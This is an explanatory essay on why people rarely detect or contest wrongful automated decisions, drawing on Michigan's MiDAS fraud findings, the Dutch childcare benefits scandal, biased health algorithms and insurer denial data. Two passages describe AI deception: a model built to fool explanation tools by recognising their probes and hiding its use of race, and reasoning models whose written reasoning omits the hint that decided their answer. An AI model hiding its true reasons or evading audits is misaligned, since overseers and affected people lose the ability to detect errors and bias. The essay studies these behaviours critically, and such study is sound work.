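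Outside recruitment, too, many people don't know that such software exists. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports on a representative survey of 3,513 UK residents. It describes software that assesses eligibility for welfare, the risk of cancer and the likelihood of repaying a loan as already in use but little discussed in public. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence* reports that only 18 percent of adults in this survey had heard of AI in welfare assessments and 24 percent in loan decisions, compared with 93 percent for driverless cars. These figures measure general awareness, and the share of claimants who know that software assessed their own claim could be lower still.

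Employees face the same difficulty after they are hired. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found that 90 percent of US firms use at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, although not all of these tools involve AI. According to *Algorithmic management*, an account of a worker survey from the European trade union federation UNI Europa, one in three workers is uninformed about such systems. Oliver Roethig, the federation's regional secretary, argued that people can hardly question decisions about their work if they don't know how those decisions are made.

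A rejected applicant can contest the decision without knowing that AI made it, and the ICO found that many employers had ordinary procedures for doing so. But she will probably blame a recruiter's judgment, and anyone who looks into her complaint will start with the recruiter. If a faulty model rejected her, the same fault may be affecting thousands of others whose cases nobody thinks to check. She may also fail to use legal rights that apply only to automated decisions.

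People can also wrongly guess that AI made a decision about them. Some employers first ask applicants whether they have the right to work in the country, and automatically reject anyone who answers no. The ICO does not count this as an automated decision, because it enforces a fixed requirement without evaluating the person. But the rejection may arrive within seconds and look just like one made by an AI model. An overseer who invited complaints about AI would therefore receive some about decisions that didn't involve AI.

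### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS applied rules that people had written rather than learning from data, but it made decisions alone, as some AI systems do. The state later admitted that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines and penalties had followed automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

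The agency also ran the system on old claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that a six-year "look back" included claims from as early as 2007. Someone who had drawn benefits in 2008 and since returned to work had little reason to expect a message from the unemployment agency.

People accused of fraud by Michigan's automated unemployment system could appeal, but they first had to know about the accusation. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports the state auditor's April 2016 finding that in 2014 the unemployment agency had failed to give accused people adequate or proper notice, which meant that they could not appeal in time. The agency had a fire-alarm channel, but people could lose the right to use it before they knew they had been accused.

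According to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017), the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and an initial state review found that 93 percent of the accusations it examined were false. InsuranceNewsNet specifies that this rate applied to findings that no human had reviewed. The agency later completed a full review of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. It reversed 85 percent of the accusations and began refunding $20.8 million, as Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports.

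Another widely reported figure, 92 percent, comes from the auditor's finding that only 8 percent of appeals ended with the agency's accusation upheld. But people who appeal may have better cases than people who don't, and those who never received notice could not appeal, so the full review is a better guide to how often the agency was wrong.

The errors came to light partly because the agency took people's money. It seized paychecks and income tax refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). People who had missed the accusation could still notice a smaller paycheck. Claimants sued in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal nonprofit, brought another suit, which the agency settled in early 2017. In *Unemployment Insurance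 Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency promised clearer forms and said it would continue to hold off collecting money while an appeal was pending.

The *Bauserman* plaintiffs waited much longer. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The affected people had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024). The settlement covered only people who had lost wages or other assets to the state on or after March 9, 2015, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of automated systems.

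Fire-alarm oversight eventually worked in Michigan, after almost two years of false accusations, because the agency took large sums from people who already had the money. The woman who never saw the lumber ad will have no such loss to alert her that a decision was made about her.

### Human decisions were hidden too

Long before they had software, employers and officials made decisions that the people affected could not detect. A recruiter could throw away an application after reading the name at the top, and a company could advertise a job only in a newspaper that few women read. The people who lost out were often no better informed than they would be today. A careless human decision may be harder to investigate, since it can leave no record. Michigan could review tens of thousands of past fraud findings, but nobody can review the reasons of a recruiter who skimmed a pile of letters twenty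 years ago.

AI did not create the problem, but it can make it larger, partly because of scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022 that went through pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants with online games and whose clients included 156 employers. Each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, far too many for a hiring manager to read, and the company's models advised against 41.8 percent of them. Bommasani and colleagues treat this advice as a rejection, because a human was unlikely to consider the application further.

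When employers use similar assessments, applicants have more trouble recognizing the cause of a rejection. Applicants play mostly the same games whichever employer they apply to, and pymetrics reuses their results for up to 330 days. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the models advised rejecting 4 percent from all ten. If each position independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, about one person in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten. This comparison is crude, because some positions reject more people than others and some applicants are weaker, but Bommasani and colleagues' analysis also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They then calculated how every applicant would have fared with every model and found that at least one model would have recommended each of them, so even the people rejected everywhere they applied were suitable for at least one job.

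*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether employers that share software must all reject the same people. If employers rank candidates in the same order, the best candidates soon take jobs, and someone rejected by one firm may rank near the top of those still available to the next. But the paper acknowledges that this argument fails when every firm hires only people who score above a fixed threshold. The pymetrics data are closer to the fixed-threshold case, since Bommasani and colleagues count any score below 0.5 as a rejection, no matter how many candidates remain.

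To an applicant, rejections from ten employers look like ten separate judgments. If ten recruiters had each read her application, she might reasonably conclude that she was aiming too high. But if all ten rejections were based on one company's games, she learns much less from the later ones than she thinks, and she is likely to blame herself for what may be a fault in the software. The employers can't see the pattern either, because each knows only about its own rejection.

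AI also allows companies to make decisions where they previously made none. A newspaper printed the same job ads in every copy, so a woman could see the jobs aimed at men by buying the paper, as could a journalist or an official who suspected discrimination. Ali and colleagues contrast this with Facebook, which chooses an ad for each user and doesn't let outsiders inspect most of the results. A user can't find out that Facebook has predicted she won't be interested in a lumber yard job.

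Supermarkets, likewise, usually put one price on the shelf for everyone. They could test a higher price in one store and a lower one in another, but customers in the same aisle could see that they were paying the same. Instacart's software could choose a price for each shopper, a kind of individual decision that shoppers had not previously had to notice or complain about.

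## Whether people can tell that the decision was wrong

Someone who knows that a lender's model has rejected her still has to judge whether the rejection was a mistake. She needs to know the reason, such as the size of her debts, and the standard to judge it by, such as the lender's limit on debt. Often she also needs to know how the lender treats other applicants, because if it waives the limit for them, she has a grievance even though her debts exceed it.

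Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that outsiders cannot meaningfully review or contest a government's actions unless they can understand them and identify who is responsible. Busuioc (2020) similarly holds in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that accountability starts with information and explanation, which then make it possible to impose consequences. Courts and parliaments can demand information and explanation, but a rejected applicant usually has only a single letter to go on.

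Some mistakes are easy to spot. If a benefits agency refuses a claim because it thinks the claimant earned $40,000 when she earned $14,000, she knows the figure is wrong. Predictions are much harder to dispute. An applicant may feel sure that she would have repaid a loan, but the lender never makes the loan, so nobody finds out. If the lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20 percent, and the estimates are accurate, nearly 80 percent of the people just over that line would have repaid. The applicant may therefore be right that she would have repaid, even though the model made no error.

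### Wrongs that exist only in group data

If an employer accepts 30 percent of men and 20 percent of equally qualified women, it rejects 800 of every 1,000 women who apply. It would have accepted 100 of those 800 at the men's rate, but nothing in the rejection letters shows which 100.

One rejection is also very weak evidence that the gap exists. Suppose the employer accepts 30 percent of men, and a woman thinks it equally likely that it accepts 30 percent of women or only 20 percent. Her chance of rejection is 70 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second. A rejection raises the probability that the employer disfavors women from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.7 + 0.8), or about 53 percent.

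Detecting the gap takes records of many applicants. Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent chance of finding a gap where none exists, and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. The number of cases they need in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The middle term measures how much results vary by chance within each group. The gap is squared in the denominator, so detecting a small gap takes many more cases. If the employer accepted 25 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the researchers would need about 1,090 cases per group.

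Somebody therefore has to collect about 580 results, including the acceptances, and know the sex of each applicant. Ten rejected women who find one another online can't show discrimination from their rejections alone, because an employer that treated men and women alike would also reject hundreds of women. Even a clear gap may arise because the men were better qualified, so the investigator needs data on qualifications too.

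*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on data of this quality to study a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. At the hospital whose records it examined, the software automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3 percent for the program, and doctors were prompted to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

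The program was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the manufacturer trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost is a plausible substitute, since sicker people generally receive more treatment. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons, including obstacles to getting care, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately therefore understated how ill Black patients were, although it did not use race as an input.

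The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

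A Black patient who narrowly missed the threshold could hardly have discovered this, because she would have needed to know that White patients with her score were healthier than she was. She knew that she was ill, but so were many people who did not qualify. Even if she had checked her score against her later medical bills, it would probably have looked about right. An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would also have found little wrong, since at the median score Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

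Doctors saw more cases than any one patient did, but they corrected little of the bias in the algorithm's scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with a small improvement, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

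After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried training the algorithm on a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758. They planned to include this change in a later version. New York's financial and health regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, asking it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

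So the alarm worked once someone could raise it. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and what later happened to the patients, a combination they call rare. The 84 percent figure comes from a trial on stored data and does not measure how many hospitals changed their practices.

### Harms that build up from defensible decisions

The health algorithm had an identifiable flaw, because it predicted the wrong thing. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city where no single decision is clearly mistaken. The city lets an AI system coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budgets. Over time, the system shifts investment toward neighborhoods that perform well and sends more police to places with more recorded incidents. Each choice serves the objectives the city approved, but together the choices widen the differences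 between neighborhoods.

A resident who complains that the city has postponed a repair on her street may get a good answer, for instance that another street carries more traffic, and an equally good one the next year. Santoro's city is hypothetical, so it illustrates how such a harm could arise but not how common it is.

Busuioc describes a related problem in predictive policing, where an algorithm's predictions can produce the data that seem to confirm them. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, and each has more than the police can record. The police start with 60 officers in the first and 40 in the second, and each officer records one offense a week. If an algorithm allocates officers in proportion to recorded offenses, it will keep sending 60 to the first neighborhood and 40 to the second, and the records will continue to support that split.

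A man arrested in the first neighborhood may well be guilty, in which case he has no grounds to call the arrest a mistake. His grievance is that he was more likely to be caught there than across town. To prove it, he would need to know how much crime the police missed in both places.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96 percent for those on low incomes. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and later calculates what each parent was entitled to, so some parents have to pay money back. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros.

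Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk-classification model that the authority introduced in 2013. Its developers had built it by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The authority automatically approved applications with low scores. It suspended payments to parents with the highest scores and passed their cases to officials, who could see the score but not the reasons for it.

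Officials asked these parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit, but often didn't answer when parents asked what was missing or incorrect. An honest parent knew that the fraud accusation was false. But she couldn't tell whether she had made a small error in her paperwork, and a small error was enough for the authority to take back the whole benefit.

Going to court did not reliably produce the missing information. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives that questioned ministers and senior officials, found that officials did not put openness and completeness first when they compiled case files for the courts or answered members of parliament. In several instances, officials gave incomplete or late information, or withheld it, because they wanted a particular legal or political result.

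The tax authority also kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters for two decades, as the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed in 2020. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, people could not find out why they were on a list, and being on one raised their score in the childcare system. A parent might therefore have needed to correct a record she did not know existed.

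A parent could not tell from her own letters that the tax authority was treating people with foreign backgrounds differently, but a daycare center in Almere dealt with many parents and noticed that half of them had lost the benefit, and that almost all of those had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality. Both reported their concerns to the Dutch data protection authority, which began an investigation, according to DutchNews (2019).

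Others had complained much earlier that the system was harsh. According to the Dutch House of Representatives report, civil servants at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that reclaiming the full benefit was a heavy punishment for parents who did not know they had done anything wrong. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, published a report on several hundred families whose benefits the authority had stopped. The government treated this as an isolated case that it had already resolved. The wider scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

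In July 2020 the data protection authority called the tax authority's handling of dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them on more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). It also fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for the blacklist, which covered more than childcare benefits (DutchNews, 2022).

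The 2020 parliamentary committee concluded that parents had not stood a chance for years, and it blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. Until October 2019, the administrative courts accepted an "all-or-nothing" approach under which a parent could lose the entire benefit over a missing signature. The committee thought that the law had not required such severity. A parent who complained at the time that the penalty was disproportionate was therefore right, even though the courts rejected the standard she was relying on. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the data protection authority, accused the highest administrative court of discrimination for upholding judgments against parents.

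A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and justice", 2024), found failures in all three branches of government, and found that members of parliament and journalists had helped drive the tough policy on fraud. This is a problem for fire-alarm oversight, which relies on journalists to raise alarms and on members of parliament to answer them. The inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority complained that "very little has changed", according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

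The model ranked applications, counted foreign citizenship against people and produced no reasons that officials could pass on. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because asking whether someone is Dutch is asking about their nationality. But the citizenship factor alone would not have raised a dual national's score, since a dual national is also a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority's findings about dual nationality therefore describe a wider problem than this factor.

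Much of the damage came from the rules and from people. The all-or-nothing approach turned small errors into debts that could reach tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labeled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, officials assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let her repay in installments. After suspecting 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials searched a database themselves and investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to find fraud whether or not it existed. Amnesty International, whose report is about the model, describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

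Even with an unbiased model, a parent with a missing signature would have lost everything once an official opened her file. If the rules had only asked her to add the signature, a biased model would still have delayed payments to more foreign parents than Dutch ones, but it would have ruined far fewer of them.

### Whether explanations help

Dutch parents got no explanation, but some laws now entitle people to one. How useful an explanation is depends on what kind it is and what has gone wrong.

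Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, subtracts twice her debt in thousands, and adds three points for each year in her current job. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 35. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 40 − 20 + 6, or 26, so the lender rejects her. The average applicant scores 49.

A feature-based explanation shows how much each piece of information contributed to the result, here in comparison with the average applicant:

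| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $50,000 | −10 |
| Debt | $10,000 | $8,000 | −4 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 5 | −9 |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The lender could tell her that it would have approved her if she had earned $9,000 more. It could equally tell her that she needed $4,500 less debt, or three more years in her job. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, hoping they would help people contest decisions without having to understand the model.

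Suppose the lender's file is wrong and she owes only $5,000. Her score should be 36, and the lender should have approved her. If she receives the table, she can see the wrong figure and complain. Telling her only that she needed to earn $9,000 more correctly describes what the model would have done with her file, but it doesn't reveal the mistake. The lender chooses which of several true explanations to give, and it has little reason to pick the one most likely to lead to a complaint.

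The table also does not show whether the model should count years in the current job, a factor that could disadvantage women who have recently returned from caring for children. Similarly, in health care, a Black patient might learn from an accurate explanation that her risk score was low because her care had cost little the year before, but she would not learn that low spending was a poor guide to health for patients like her.

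Experiments give little reason to think that explanations make people good at spotting errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model weighed each feature, while others saw only its prediction. People who saw the weights were better at predicting what a simple model would do, but worse at noticing when a model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

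In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl had people guess someone's occupation from a short biography. An AI system recommended an answer, and some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the recommendation. When the highlighted words were obviously about gender, people more often overrode recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, people tended to accept the recommendation, even when it was a stereotyped mistake. The highlights changed how much people trusted the system but did not help them tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones.

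The participants in both experiments judged other people's cases or apartments. Someone reading about her own loan knows what she owes, so she is probably better than the participants were at catching a false entry. But that knowledge gives her no advantage in judging whether the model's weights are sensible.

An explanation may also affect whether a person wants to complain. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, presented 267 people with a loan decision and found that those who received explanations thought the process informed them more fairly. The study measured opinions and did not test whether people challenged the decisions that were wrong. If explanations reassure wrongly rejected people as much as everyone else, they could lower the complaint rate without improving the decisions.

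All of this assumes that the explanation describes what the model really did. For a complex model, the lender often relies on a separate tool that feeds the model altered versions of the applicant's data and records how the result changes. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a dishonest decision-maker could defeat two popular tools of this kind. The altered data often look unlike any real person's, so the researchers built a model that could recognize such data. The model judged real people by race and the altered data by a harmless feature, and the tools often named the harmless feature as the most important.

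An explanation can misstate the reasons for a decision without anyone intending to deceive. Employers and agencies can now ask a language model to write out its reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a table of weights. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two language models multiple-choice questions that included a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may do better or worse. If a model screening job applications behaved the same way, a rejected applicant could receive clear, sensible reasons that left out the one that decided her case.

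## Who complains, and whether the overseer responds

A patient may know that her insurer has stopped paying for her nursing care, feel sure that this was wrong, and still do nothing. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, 1980) divides the path from harm to complaint into naming, blaming and claiming. A person names an experience when she recognizes that it has harmed her. She blames when she holds someone else responsible, which gives her a grievance. She claims when she takes the grievance to whoever she blames and asks for a remedy.

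People drop out all along this path. Felstiner and his colleagues point out that people who blame themselves are less likely to make a claim, so a job applicant who blames ten rejections on her own shortcomings is less likely to complain. AI can also make it harder to know whom to blame. If an insurer refuses to pay after consulting a model, the fault may lie with the employee who followed the prediction, the company that built the model, or the patient's doctor, who may have sent incomplete records.

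*Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980), by Richard Miller and Austin Sarat, used a survey of about 5,000 American households to measure how often people pursue their grievances. Of every 1,000 serious grievances, 718 led to a claim and 50 to a lawsuit. For discrimination, the figures were only 294 and 8. The survey counted only people who already believed that someone had wronged them, so the low figures for discrimination don't reflect a failure to notice it. The survey is old, however.

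### What a complaint costs

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan sort the burdens of dealing with government into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what one is entitled to and how to get it. Compliance costs include filling in forms, collecting documents and waiting on the phone. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a feeling of having no control. They write mainly about people applying for benefits, but someone who appeals a refusal faces the same burdens, often while ill or short of money because of the refusal.

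Complaining is harder for some people than for others. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) found that when the US Social Security Administration closed offices that helped people apply for disability benefits, the number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16 percent. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. The study looked at applications rather than complaints, but an appeal usually requires more paperwork than an application.

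Whether people complain also depends on how much they lost. Suppose a complaint takes three hours, which the person values at $20 each, and has a 50 percent chance of recovering the loss. On average, she gains from complaining only if she lost more than $120. If a company overcharges a million customers by $30 each, it takes $30 million and none of them has a financial reason to complain. If it took the same amount from a thousand customers, each would lose $30,000 and would recover $15,000 on average by spending $60 worth of time on a complaint. An overseer who waited for complaints would hear about the second case but probably miss the first.

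A complaint about a small loss might get the company to stop overcharging everyone, but the person who complains spends all the time and money it takes and receives a tiny part of the benefit. The economist Mancur Olson made the general version of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). One answer is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, argued that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30" when he defended such suits in 2004.

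A company can estimate in advance how few people will contest a small loss, as a dispute over the insurer Cigna shows. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx checks whether a test matches the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna says it is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI. One refusal left a patient with a $350 bill for a blood test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal such a refusal. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in October 2026 patients asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, arguing that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the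 case.

### How often patients appeal

Health insurance has unusually good figures on how many people challenge a decision, because the US government requires some insurers to report them. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal program mainly for those over 65. Nearly everyone in these plans needs the insurer's approval before some kinds of treatment, which is called prior authorization. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), a study by the health policy research organization KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 80.7 percent of those appeals.

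Appeals are much rarer among people who buy their own insurance through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million refused claims for care already provided by doctors and hospitals in the plans' networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, about 0.3 percent, and insurers upheld the refusal in 66 percent of those appeals.

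Many of these patients may have had little to complain about. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5 percent concerned whether the care was medically necessary. But some patients also don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 survey, KFF found that only 34 percent of marketplace customers knew they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, compared with 58 percent of people in Medicare. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the previous year filed a formal appeal.

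| Decisions | Period | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appealed refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims | 2024 | about 0.3% | about 34% |

The 80.7 percent covers only the refusals that someone chose to appeal, so, like the success rate of appeals in Michigan, it is not an error rate. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every other refusal was sound, insurers were wrong in about 9 percent of their refusals. If all the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong too, the figure would be about 98 percent. An overseer can't tell from the appeals alone where in that range the true rate lies. Even the lower figure may be too high, since KFF notes that some reversals may have happened because the first request lacked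 the necessary documents.

Figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, show how much the choice to appeal can matter. In 2022, 19.6 percent of refusals for ambulance transport were appealed, and about 26 percent of those appeals succeeded. For medical equipment and supplies, only 1.5 percent of refusals were appealed, but nearly 64 percent of those appeals succeeded. An overseer would worry more about ambulances if it ranked the two services by appeal rate and more about equipment if it ranked them by success rate, but neither ranking would show which service had more wrongful refusals.

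KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer results for ordinary requests to the largest insurers in 2025. Insurers reversed 67 percent of the refusals appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43 percent in marketplace plans. The Medicare Advantage figure may be higher because, by law, a case goes automatically to an outside reviewer if the insurer rejects the appeal, which gives the insurer a reason to look carefully. The insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports approving 0 percent of requests after appeal may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

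None of these figures separates refusals that involved AI from those that didn't. An overseer can also collect information and make little use of it. The government has published figures on refused marketplace claims since the 2015 plan year, but KFF reports that it has so far not used them to oversee insurers.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known legal fight over AI and insurance refusals concerns nH Predict, a tool owned by naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*,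 an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate and other families sued in November 2023.

The families allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed these refusals, and that about 90 percent of the appealed refusals were reversed. People on social media have since described nH Predict as having a 90 percent error rate. If the allegation is true, 10,000 refusals would have led to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody can work out from those 20 appeals how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

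UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. Its health services business, Optum, told Becker's that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). But according to internal documents cited in the article, naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, and employees who missed it risked discipline. An employee under that target would have little freedom to disagree with the prediction, even if she formally made the decision.

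In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the families' claims because federal law overrode them. He let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused the limit, which would have restricted the evidence at first to patients who had complained.

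In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company had designed it to replace doctors' judgment. It also required records from the company's internal AI Review Board, but let UnitedHealth withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This does not prove that the tool caused the rise. The court has deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

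The families also argue that everyone in the proposed class overpaid for their insurance, because they would not have paid as much if they had known about the tool. This loss would be small and spread over many people, most of whom could not have noticed it. UnitedHealth wants to invoke a doctrine that generally stops courts from awarding damages over prices filed with a regulator. The families objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company had known about their theory for years and had raised this defense too late.

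In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to approve the class. She expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did not need to wait for a lawsuit to investigate a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility at all. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reviewed requests from June 2024. Insurers refused 12 percent of the requests, patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed refusals, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The American Hospital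 Association adds that naviHealth handled half of all the requests and refused 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves, and that insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's appealed refusals. These figures do not establish that nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care, played a part in admissions.

### Who stays silent

Studies of city complaint lines suggest that some people are less likely to complain than others, which makes complaints an unreliable way for an overseer to compare places or groups. New York residents call 311 to report problems such as fallen trees or apartments without heat. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Constantine Kontokosta, Boyeong Hong and Kristi Korsberg (2017) used building records and past violations to predict which buildings would have heating and hot water problems, then compared the predictions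 with the complaints. Residents complained less than expected in neighborhoods with more unemployment, more ethnic minority residents and more people who spoke limited English.

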